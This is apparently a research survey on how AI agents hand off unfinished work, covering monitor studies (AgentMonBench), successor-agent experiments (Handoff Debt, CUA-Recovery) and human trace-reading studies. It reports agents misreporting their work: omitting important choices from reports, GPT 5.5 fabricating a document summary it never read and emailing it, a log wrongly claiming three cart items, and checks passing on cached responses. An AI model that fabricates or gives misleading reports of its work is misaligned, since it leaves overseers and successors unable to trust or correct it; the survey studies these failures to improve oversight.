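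They tested eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When the monitors read the original FeedbackTrace records, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. On SilentSwap, the best model (Kimi K3) scored 0.69 out of 1 for explaining what had changed, and the weakest scored 0.125. Averaged over three models, monitors found correct evidence in 67% of the FeedbackTrace sessions with the shortest third of the records, but in only 42% of those with the longest third.

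Organising the records helped somewhat. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups each user request with the actions and responses that followed it, then arranges these groups by task before the monitor reads them. This raised the best result on FeedbackTrace from 55% to 61%. Most of the monitors improved, even though the program does not assess which actions matter.

They also used the program to help Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review its own work on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. Codex disclosed none of the key issues on its own and all of them with the review step. In one task, the checks on an outside service passed because the software was reusing stored responses, and no live request reached the service. A report that the checks had passed would have been accurate, but a successor would reasonably have concluded from it that the connection worked. These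 five selected cases show that such a review can work, but they are not enough to estimate how often it will.

AgentMonBench provides little evidence of how many important choices agents leave out of their reports. FeedbackTrace includes only sessions where the user noticed a problem and objected, so it misses the choices nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous for a successor. Both studies used SWE-chat, but neither measured what share of the important choices in an ordinary session reaches the final report.

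### Handing the work to a second agent

KC and Budathoki tested records by giving them to a second AI agent that took over an interrupted task. At each of 181 interruption points, this successor received the project's files exactly as the first agent had left them. They varied only what came with the files: nothing, the raw trace (everything the first agent had done and seen up to that point), a free-form summary, or a structured note. The first agent always used the model Qwen3.6-27B. Three models each served as the successor, for a total of 2,172 runs.

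They measured effort in events, counting each action by the model and each result from a tool. A task counted as solved if the final code passed the official tests.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Files and raw trace | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
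| Files and summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
| Files and structured note | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

The records clearly reduced effort. The raw trace cut the median number of events by 57% to 59%, and the notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The saving persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated some runs and when they used other models as the first agent. They call the extra work that a successor does without good records "handoff debt". Successors with only the files had to rerun tests and work out why the code had changed.

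The effect on success was smaller. The raw trace raised the solved rate for every successor, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The notes produced a statistically significant gain only for Devstral, the weakest successor when given only the files. KC and Budathoki did not adjust for multiple comparisons, and the raw-trace gains for Qwen and Gemma (p = 0.035 and 0.029) would not remain significant after a strict adjustment.

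The overall rates also combine different kinds of takeover. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24% of the tasks, and the best records raised this to 24% to 28%. For Gemma, both kinds of note slightly lowered the rate.

Records helped more at the 61 points where the first agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Devstral kept the solution intact 77% of the time with only the files and 98% of the time with a summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra successes Devstral had overall with the summary, so much of the summary's value for this model came from keeping it from undoing finished work. A person who takes over from an agent that crashed after its last edit but before its final report could make the same mistake.

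Software fills in seven of the structured note's 14 fields. These include the changed source files, the last test command, any other files the agent left behind, the result of testing since the last change, the evidence from the last test, and a label for the state of the work. The model fills in the other seven, which include its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the failures it encountered, and a recommended next action.

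If the billing agent had left such a note, the currency mistake would have been in the half the model writes, which would have described the problem as a formatting error in some invoices, now repaired. None of the seven fields filled in by software would have contradicted this, because they cover files and tests, not the meaning of the data. They might also have omitted the scheduler entry, since the agent created it outside the project's files.

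The structured note was also no better overall than the free-form summary. Solved rates with the two formats differed by no more than about one percentage point for every successor. KC and Budathoki argue, reasonably, that fixed fields make a handoff easier to inspect and reuse, but their results don't show that the fields make it more successful.

KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the records as historical evidence and not as truth, to take the requirements from the original task, and to avoid starting again unless the existing work was clearly wrong. Because all the successors had these instructions, the experiment can't show whether they helped. When KC and Budathoki inspected runs by hand, they still found successors that trusted the first agent's interpretation too much and continued down an unproductive path.

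They also found that some notes kept the general story but left out the one test command or warning the successor needed, and that some raw traces were so cluttered that the successor struggled to tell dead ends from useful evidence. On one task, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. On another, only the successor with the structured note did, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial repair. On a third, the successors with the raw trace and the summary both succeeded, but the one with the structured note failed because the note left unclear whether the tests had passed.

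### Successors with no warning of an error

In *Handoff Debt*, the successor knew that another agent had done the earlier work and that this work might be wrong. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no such warning. These agents use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and in some cases typed commands, on tasks that involve several applications. Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs and found the step where each went wrong. They then restored the computer to its state at that step, or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, and had the same agent continue with the earlier history as its own. This produced 2,250 starting points. They corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each starting point contained exactly one original error.

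The errors were often hard to see when they happened, and the median delay before one became obvious was 17 steps. Among the errors that surfaced during the run, 60% surfaced only at the final step. In one case, GPT 5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, but invented a work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline, and sent them. In another, an agent counted nine award categories in a list of ten and ordered nine trophies.

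A language model judged whether each successor had recognised that something was wrong with the earlier work. The recognition rate ranged from 7.8% to 44.0%, depending on the agent and on how many steps had passed since the error. The judge read only the first three passages of reasoning after the takeover, so the rate excludes errors that the agent noticed later. Strong agents were not necessarily good at recognising errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a separate set of tasks when it started from the beginning, but recognised no more than 18.5% of its own inherited errors, however many steps had passed.

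Noticing an error also helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the error completed the task, compared with 12.2% of the runs in which it did not. Agents often identified a problem and then left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. In Endsley's terms, they had some perception of the problem but had not understood its cause or what it would affect.

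The results for the strongest agents are based on few cases because those agents failed less often. Of the 2,250 starting points, only 69 came from GPT 5.5 and 139 from Claude Opus 4.8, spread over six distances from the error. The 44.0% result is for Claude Opus 4.8 at a single distance, where it completed none of the tasks, and a few different outcomes would have changed that figure noticeably.

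Hu and colleagues also wrote a version of the instructions that warns the successor that the earlier steps contain one or more serious errors, without giving their location or type, and tells it to find and fix them before completing the task. They report results only for agents that didn't receive the warning, so the study doesn't show how much a warning would help.

Their training data gives a hint about whether more specific warnings help. They had a fairly weak model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continue from erroneous states to produce examples of successful recovery, and gave it increasingly detailed help. It was first told which step was wrong, then what evidence contradicted that step, and then which data the error had affected, with eight attempts at each level. A stronger model stepped in only when all 24 attempts had failed. Their cost estimates list 3,350 attempts by the stronger model,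 so for thousands of states even an exact description of the error was not enough for the weaker one. A more capable successor might need much less help.

### What a full trace costs a reader

The raw trace produced the largest savings in *Handoff Debt*, but a person does not take in 87,000 characters of opening text at once as an AI successor does. KC and Budathoki measured the median length of the opening text in each condition, which allows a rough estimate of reading time. With only the task and the instructions, the text had 7,200 characters. The raw trace added about 80,000, the summary 2,600 and the structured note 2,800.

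At six characters per word, counting the space, the raw trace adds about 13,300 words. A person reading 240 words a minute, a reasonable assumption for ordinary prose, would need about 55 minutes to read it. The summary adds about 430 words, and it and the structured note would each take under two minutes. One raw trace in ten made the opening text at least 150,000 characters long, which would take about an hour and 45 minutes to read. The longest was 471,000 characters, which would take nearly five and a half hours.

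KC and Budathoki chose tasks from two difficulty levels: tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour, and tasks that take one to four hours. For the easier tasks, reading the whole trace could take a person as long as redoing the task. Reading twice as fast would still take almost half an hour.

The 55-minute estimate is calculated as if the log were prose, but a log contains file paths, code, error messages and long listings, often repeated with small changes. A single database command may need several minutes of thought, while hundreds of lines of routine output need none. Entries appear in chronological order, not order of importance, and a later one can make an earlier one obsolete. Understanding every line may therefore take far more than 55 minutes, while finding a particular command may take less than a minute.

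Experiments with AI successors can't settle which records are best for people, mainly because most people will search or skim. The extra detail in a raw trace helped AI agents that had the whole trace in context. A person who skips most of it may gain nothing from that detail, and could do better with a two-minute summary even if it leaves something out. The best record also differed between models. Devstral gained substantially from the notes and Gemma hardly at all, so there is little reason to expect people to match any one model.

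AI successors also differ from people in what they know. A person taking over the billing service might know what a blank currency field meant, or could call the engineer who began the job. An AI successor in *Handoff Debt* had the task description, the files and whatever record it received. Solving a task also doesn't show that the successor understood it, since an agent can pass the official tests without knowing why the first agent changed a file. These experiments are most reliable for showing whether the record contained the information at all. If a successor succeeds with the raw trace and fails with the summary, the summary may have left out something useful, although a single run could also differ by chance.

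A person can search a log quickly, but only if they know what to look for. In the case of the invented project summary, a person could search GPT 5.5's log for the step that opened the document and find within seconds that there wasn't one, but nothing in the agent's email would have prompted them to look.

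## Experiments in which people read an agent's trace

In 2026 several research groups gave people agents' traces or finished work and tested them on it. Some asked participants what had happened in the trace, some asked whether the agent's answer was right, and one had participants repair faulty code. In one study, readers with the better display answered 95% of the questions correctly, while in another, participants fixed 39% of the defects. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in tasks.

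### Finding things in the trace

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, a display for the coding agent OpenCode, and tested it in *From Watching to Steering*. VibeTrace draws a run as a flow diagram in which each action is a node, longer actions have larger nodes, and failed actions are red. The researchers wrote one multiple-choice question about each of ten stretches of real coding sessions, asking what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it.

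Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered all ten questions online, five with VibeTrace's diagram and five with OpenCode's ordinary text output. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the text, and averaged 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the text.

Questions about what the agent did and where it failed test Level 1 (perception). Questions about causes test Level 2 (comprehension), but only for past events. No question type covered what would happen next.

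Each person used both formats, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for accuracy, p < 0.001 for time). But the people who built the display also wrote the questions, and a question about where a run failed is easy to answer when the display shows the failed step in red. In the billing case, the 1,140 rejected invoices might well show up as a red node. The command that scheduled the Sunday switch ran without an error, so it would look like any other node.

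Yan and colleagues also describe a user checking a long run in which the agent had compared two interface techniques. He saw three red nodes in the diagram and opened them one by one. The first was a temporary limit on web searches that had done no harm. To understand the other two, he clicked the last node, read the closing summary, and learned that the agent had no permission to write files. The diagram helped him find the failures quickly, but he got the explanation from the summary rather than the steps.

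Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (XAI means explainable AI), asked 20 people to explain a coding agent's failures in their own words. The agent ran on GPT-4 and failed in 32 of its 87 runs on short programming problems. Ten participants were software developers, and ten had jobs such as product management and design. Each read about three failures, one in each of three forms, and had to say what went wrong, why, and what would fix it.

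| What the participants read | Developers | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 42% accuracy on the cause, 8.4 minutes | 18%, 12.8 minutes |
| Raw trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice | 68%, 5.2 minutes | 52%, 7.1 minutes |
| Report from Joshi's system, with a flow diagram, the cause and suggested fixes | 89%, 3.0 minutes | 76%, 4.2 minutes |

The question about causes tests Level 2. Asking the reader to propose a fix partly tests Level 3 (projection), because the reader has to predict what a change would do.

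The raw-trace row is the most useful for takeovers. Developers who knew that a run on a short programming problem had failed spent more than eight minutes on its trace and still scored below half on the cause of the failure. In *Handoff Debt*, the raw trace saved AI successors the most effort, but the readers in Joshi's experiment did worst with it.

The row for Joshi's own system is harder to interpret. Its report states the cause and recommends a fix, so a reader could score well by repeating it. The system put only 26 of the 32 failures in the right category, and the paper doesn't show how well readers did when the report was wrong. Developers' confidence rose from 3.2 with the raw trace to 6.1 with the report, on a scale of 1 to 7, but the study's design doesn't show whether a wrong report would have made them less confident.

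The ranking of the three forms is more believable than the size of the gaps between them. Joshi worked alone and tested his own tool, and each person saw one failure in each form. Averages such as 42% and 89% imply that graders gave partial credit, since ten answers marked simply right or wrong would average to a multiple of 10%, but Joshi doesn't explain how it was awarded. In the abstract, he claims 73% higher accuracy in proposing fixes, which matches neither group's results.

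### Judging whether the answer is right

Often an agent finishes without any sign of trouble, so the reader has no known failure to explain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this situation, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works through a web browser. Its interface shows the plan, a text description of each action and summaries of groups of actions, next to a live view of the browser and stored screenshots.

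The first study looked at how people check the agent with the existing interface. Participants started three tasks at once, asking the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, collect all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site in a file, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participant and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium in ten of twelve, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

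The one failed pizza order is the clearest case of a reader trusting a record over the thing it describes. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Earlier examples in this field involve log entries that were true when written and later went out of date, while this entry was wrong from the start. The failure is at Level 1, and a glance at the cart would have prevented it. It happened to only one person, so we can't tell how common it is, but it does show that a single wrong entry can mislead a reader when it looks like every other entry and gives no reason for doubt.

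In the aquarium task, the errors came from the agent's assumptions. In six attempts it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other by happening to be watching at that moment. Someone who came back later would have had to find the assumption in the trace. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway.

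The researchers then compared three handmade summaries to find a better way of presenting the trace. Participants judged finished tasks as if returning to tasks they had set earlier, and they could still consult the full trace. They could answer that the result was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell.

| Display | What it contains | Right judgements when the agent's answer was wrong | Right judgements overall | Average time |
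|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps as a diagram | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer with a written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

These differences are only suggestive. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder tasks. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the opening study.

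Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart encourages that judgement because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website and searched a sensible directory, but not whether it read the page correctly. Readers of the specification went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for readers of the flowchart and twice for readers of the citation display. Some specification readers disliked how far removed the checklist was from the story of the run, and that distance may be partly why they went back to the trace.

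One participant objected to citations because they lead the reader along the agent's own route: "We can only validate by the path they go through". This is the framing problem, since the links make it easy to confirm that a source supports the answer but leave out the sources that the agent never opened. The specification display did the most to expose the agent's choices, because its list of assumptions implied that other paths existed. Participants praised this list, and two used it to find errors.

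The interface in the final study combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with a recreation of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

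Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread among individual results:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) ÷ standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1 that offsets a bias in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives about −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. A negative value means participants took less time with the new interface. The 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no saving.

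Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% with the new one (37 of 48), a g of 0.18 with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The paper's averages imply that participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one, and that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The new interface therefore didn't help participants catch more errors, but they caught the same number faster.

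But their confidence in those 11 mistaken judgements was higher with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The researchers suspect that the green ticks in the checklist caused this. They had designed the annotations to follow the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. The reader then saw the agent's mistake in a tidier and more convincing form. Any software-made summary that takes the agent's claims as input has the same weakness.

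The estimates are rough because each study had only 12 participants, all from one firm and all reading the output of one system. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the measured difference between the two interfaces. The researchers were testing their own design, so their finding that it made people more confident in their mistakes is easier to believe than a favorable one would be. Judging an answer against a request is mainly a Level 2 task and required no prediction, though Level 1 lapses also occurred.

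### Repairing work that passes its checks

A successor also has to fix what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python working with a coding agent on six small tasks, in each of which the agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, and participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic behaviour.

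The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the checks fail and a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable data. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

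In one task, the function had to add up the charges of a gym's members, but the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this mistake. A participant had to find it by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member and seeing that the total was not zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got. In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. In 40, the checking related to a specific risk in the requirements, and in 35 it produced output that exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two more attempts by less targeted means. Producing and seeing the output belongs to Level 1, and understanding it to Level 2. Five attempts failed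 between these levels, because the participant had the evidence on the screen but missed its meaning. The largest drop came earlier, when participants chose what to test. Many reran an existing example, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, which is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' argument about overseers. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who found the defect took longer than those who didn't, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. The researchers think these people may have been reading or reasoning when they weren't typing.

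Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, in the hope that gaze would show who was really checking. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect had fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute than people who didn't. Among the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed, with more fixations per minute in the task they got right. Heart and breathing measurements didn't separate success from failure either. A company could not use such signals to confirm that a successor had understood the work.

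Visible failures may have made people more careful for a while. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failing checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, with 8% to 75% of defects fixed, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, a successor would be most alert just after finding a mistake, and a few accurate entries would be enough to end that alertness.

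The study differs from a takeover in ways that probably made the participants' task easier but also made them less careful. They had a complete written brief, had asked for the code themselves and had one function to inspect, all of which a successor may lack. Some said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if it mattered.

### Why the results seem to clash

VibeTrace and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison both tested diagrams of an agent's steps, but VibeTrace's diagram raised accuracy to 95%, while the flowchart in the comparison was associated with the worst judgements of the three displays. The pizza order explains most of this difference. A new reader of that participant's log should answer three if asked how many items the agent recorded adding to the cart, but two if asked how many the restaurant would deliver. A better display of the log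 helps with the first question, but not with the second if it repeats the false entry.

The trace contained the answer to every question in the VibeTrace study. But the aquarium's real youth price was not on any of the pages the agent had used, and the evidence of the refund error did not exist until somebody ran the right test. In those two cases, a reader could understand the whole record and still be wrong about the work.

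Readers also differed in what they knew beforehand. Joshi told his participants that the run had failed, and some of the VibeTrace questions asked where an error was. The people judging Magentic-UI's answers had to decide whether there was an error at all, and could stop as soon as they felt satisfied. Multiple-choice questions also help readers, since the right answer is among the options. This may partly explain why readers of plain text logs scored 76% in Yan and colleagues' study while developers with raw traces scored 42% in Joshi's.

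The results that apply to a successor therefore depend on how the agent stopped. After a crash, or a run that ends in failing tests, the successor knows something went wrong, and a clear display of the steps should help find it. After a run that ends in a confident final report, the successor is in a position more like that of the people who accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. The billing case contains both situations. The successor can tell from the spending cap that the work is incomplete, but the wrongly converted invoices look finished.

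Readers' confidence did not help them tell these situations apart. It rose with Joshi's reports, which were probably right in most cases, and it also rose with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklists on answers that readers got wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were highly confident whether or not they had fixed the defect.

### Continuing an agent's unfinished work

People in these studies explained a run, judged a result or repaired a function, but none took over a half-finished task from an agent. Searches of research preprints in October 2026 turned up no experiment comparing takeovers with and without the agent's summary. The searches didn't cover medical databases or the wider web, so such an experiment may exist.

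The nearest design is still that of KC and Budathoki, who varied what a successor received but used AI agents as the successors. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) also tests AI models. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, keeps the earlier work and the point of handoff the same and compares how well different models recover the relevant evidence and meet the remaining requirements.

In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), sixteen developers supervised several coding agents at once, with and without a tool that logged and summarised each agent's work and showed which agents needed attention. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported better situation awareness and easier recovery of context after switching between agents. They did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting an agent. The participants had started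 the agents themselves, so they already knew something about the work. Even so, the tool helped them keep up more than it helped them intervene, which a successor would also have to do.

Handover research outside software has a similar gap. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) interrupted people during a task that involved searching and moving around a space, and had them write a report for a successor. The researchers then combined each of 13 reports with an automatic record of the same session. They scored reports by estimating how much searching each would spare the successor and how much false information it would pass on. The combined reports scored better than either source alone. But the successor was hypothetical, and Bishop and colleagues state that they did not observe anyone resuming the task.

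Designers have already proposed handoff procedures. In *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a second agent detects when the first is failing and passes the task to a person, who receives the conversation log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and a summary of the failing agent's reasoning. The evidence from Magentic-UI's users suggests that this summary deserves the most testing, because they cited a reasonable-looking process when they accepted wrong answers.

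One practical obstacle to the missing experiment is that people remember tasks they have already done. KC and Budathoki could give the same model the same interrupted task four times, each time with a different record and no memory of earlier attempts. With people, every comparison needs different participants or different tasks of matched difficulty.

The number of people required depends on what the researchers measure. A common rule of thumb for comparing two separate groups is to put 16 ÷ g² people in each, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size g at the usual significance threshold. If a summary saved as much time as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study (g = −0.65), about 38 people per group would be enough. Comparing success rates requires a much larger sample. If a summary raised the share of completed tasks from 50% to 55%, roughly the gain for Qwen in *Handoff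 Debt*, the same rule gives about 1,600 takeovers in each condition. Studies of human successors could more easily measure time and answers to questions about the state of the work, asked without warning.

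## Experiments on anchoring to a machine's account

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then asked people to estimate the share. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%, according to Jason Collins's *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025). The number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so any influence it had was a mistake.

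An agent's final report usually contains useful information. A successor who agrees with the agent may be anchored to its view, sensibly deferring to a source that is usually right, or avoiding the work of checking. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case.

### Telling anchoring from deference and effort

Staying close to a good starting value is often correct, so closeness alone doesn't prove anchoring. Experimenters can separate anchoring from deference and avoidance of effort by changing one condition at a time. A true anchor should influence people even when they know it is meaningless. Deference should rise and fall with the source's track record, and avoidance of effort should depend on how much work it takes to disagree. The remedies also differ, since reading the files before the report might reduce anchoring but would do little for someone who doesn't want to rerun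 the tests.

Researchers who study advice often measure its influence with a ratio called the weight on advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose the successor in the billing case glances at the log and guesses that the copy needs another 60 hours. The successor then finds the agent's forecast of 40 hours and settles on 45. The weight is (45 − 60) ÷ (40 − 60), or 0.75.

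That sounds like a lot of influence, but the copy really needed 47 hours, so the advice cut the successor's error from 13 hours to two. Whether 0.75 was a sensible weight depends on how reliable each estimate usually is. If the two estimates err independently and neither tends to run high or low, the best weight on the advice is:

Best weight = variance of own errors ÷ (variance of own errors + variance of adviser's errors)

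If the successor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours and the agent's have one of 5 hours, the best weight on the agent's estimate is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8, so the successor moved slightly too little toward it. If both have a standard deviation of 10 hours, the best weight is 0.5 and the successor moved too far.

The ratio has two drawbacks for studying takeovers. It requires an initial estimate, and a successor who opened the final report first doesn't have one. It also requires numerical estimates, and there is no halfway point between diagnoses such as "these invoices have a formatting error" and "a blank field means the customer's own currency". Researchers can only count how many people adopt each diagnosis.

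### Whether following AI advice is anchoring at all

Collins objects to how some researchers apply the term "anchoring" to AI. His example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI's predictions. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. In the test, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers often followed the wrong predictions, and Rastogi and colleagues called this anchoring bias.

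Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, because the experimenters had given them a false figure and training examples that supported it. They could have avoided being misled when the AI was wrong only by ignoring it, which would have lost them its help when it was right. In the study's second experiment, people with AI help did worse than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong and better on the cases it got right. Overall accuracy was about the same in every condition.

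He also argues that the usual problem is too little anchoring. In a meta-analysis of 106 studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, which suggests that people often override good advice.

Collins is right that we can't call reliance on advice a bias without saying how good the advice appeared to be. His claim about too little anchoring applies less well to takeovers, because people in prediction experiments have little besides the advice to go on, while a successor can open the log. Suppose checking one of the agent's claims takes a minute, and a wrong claim would lead to five hours of repair. The check is worth making if more than one such claim in 300 is wrong. An agent with a 95% record deserves a good deal of belief, but the successor should still check, because one claim in 20 is wrong.

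### When disagreeing takes work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on effort. Its 2,784 participants were online workers who checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and decided whether the figure was correct. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

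Having to enter the right figure made people reject fewer suggestions, whether the suggestions were correct or wrong. Their accuracy was therefore no worse than the other group's (68% compared with 66%), and the small difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. Disagreeing is likely to take much more work for a successor, who may have to discard the agent's edits and start the repair again.

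Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This had no measurable effect on how participants handled the next seven, so people did not form a lasting impression of the AI from its early performance. The result counts against the hint in Dissanayake and colleagues' much smaller study that people check more carefully just after a visible failure, although a programming task demands more than reading a table. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference either. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong suggestions.

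Detection depended heavily on the type of error. People caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that broke the rules for which emissions count. This pattern resembles the currency mistake in the billing case. But every participant received AI suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't show whether the suggestions caused these misses or whether people would have misunderstood the rules anyway.

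### Summaries that change the reader's impression

A summary can influence people through its tone even when it contains no false figures. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases, for instance from negative to neutral. To test whether such changes affect decisions, Alessa and colleagues gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues added that readers of the summaries would pay 4.5% more.

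The abstract describes this result as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely. The result also comes from extreme examples, which the researchers picked from cases where the AI had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4% of Amazon review summaries made that change. The most common shift was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers.

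Each participant read either the review or the summary, so the experiment shows that people believe a misleading account when they have nothing to compare it with. A successor who reads only the agent's final report is in the same position. The experiment doesn't show that people keep believing an account after seeing the evidence.

Participants did have other material to read in the experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), which showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. People's attitudes moved toward the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Moving the summary from the middle to the top added 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed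 harms, and 0.10 when it stressed benefits, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

These topics had no agreed answer, so a change in attitude was not necessarily an error. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the order of reading, because people may look at a summary in the middle of a page before reading anything above it.

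### Starting from someone else's diagnosis

Code review is closer to a takeover, because the reviewer has the full code as well as any summary of its problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals, write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews on their own and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written, which listed every planted fault and was presented as machine-made.

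ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average and missed some serious ones, including a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of base 16. The developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50% of the faults, the same as the developers who worked alone. In the regression, the estimated odds of finding a given fault were almost equal for the two groups, but the uncertainty ranged from about half the odds to about double, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

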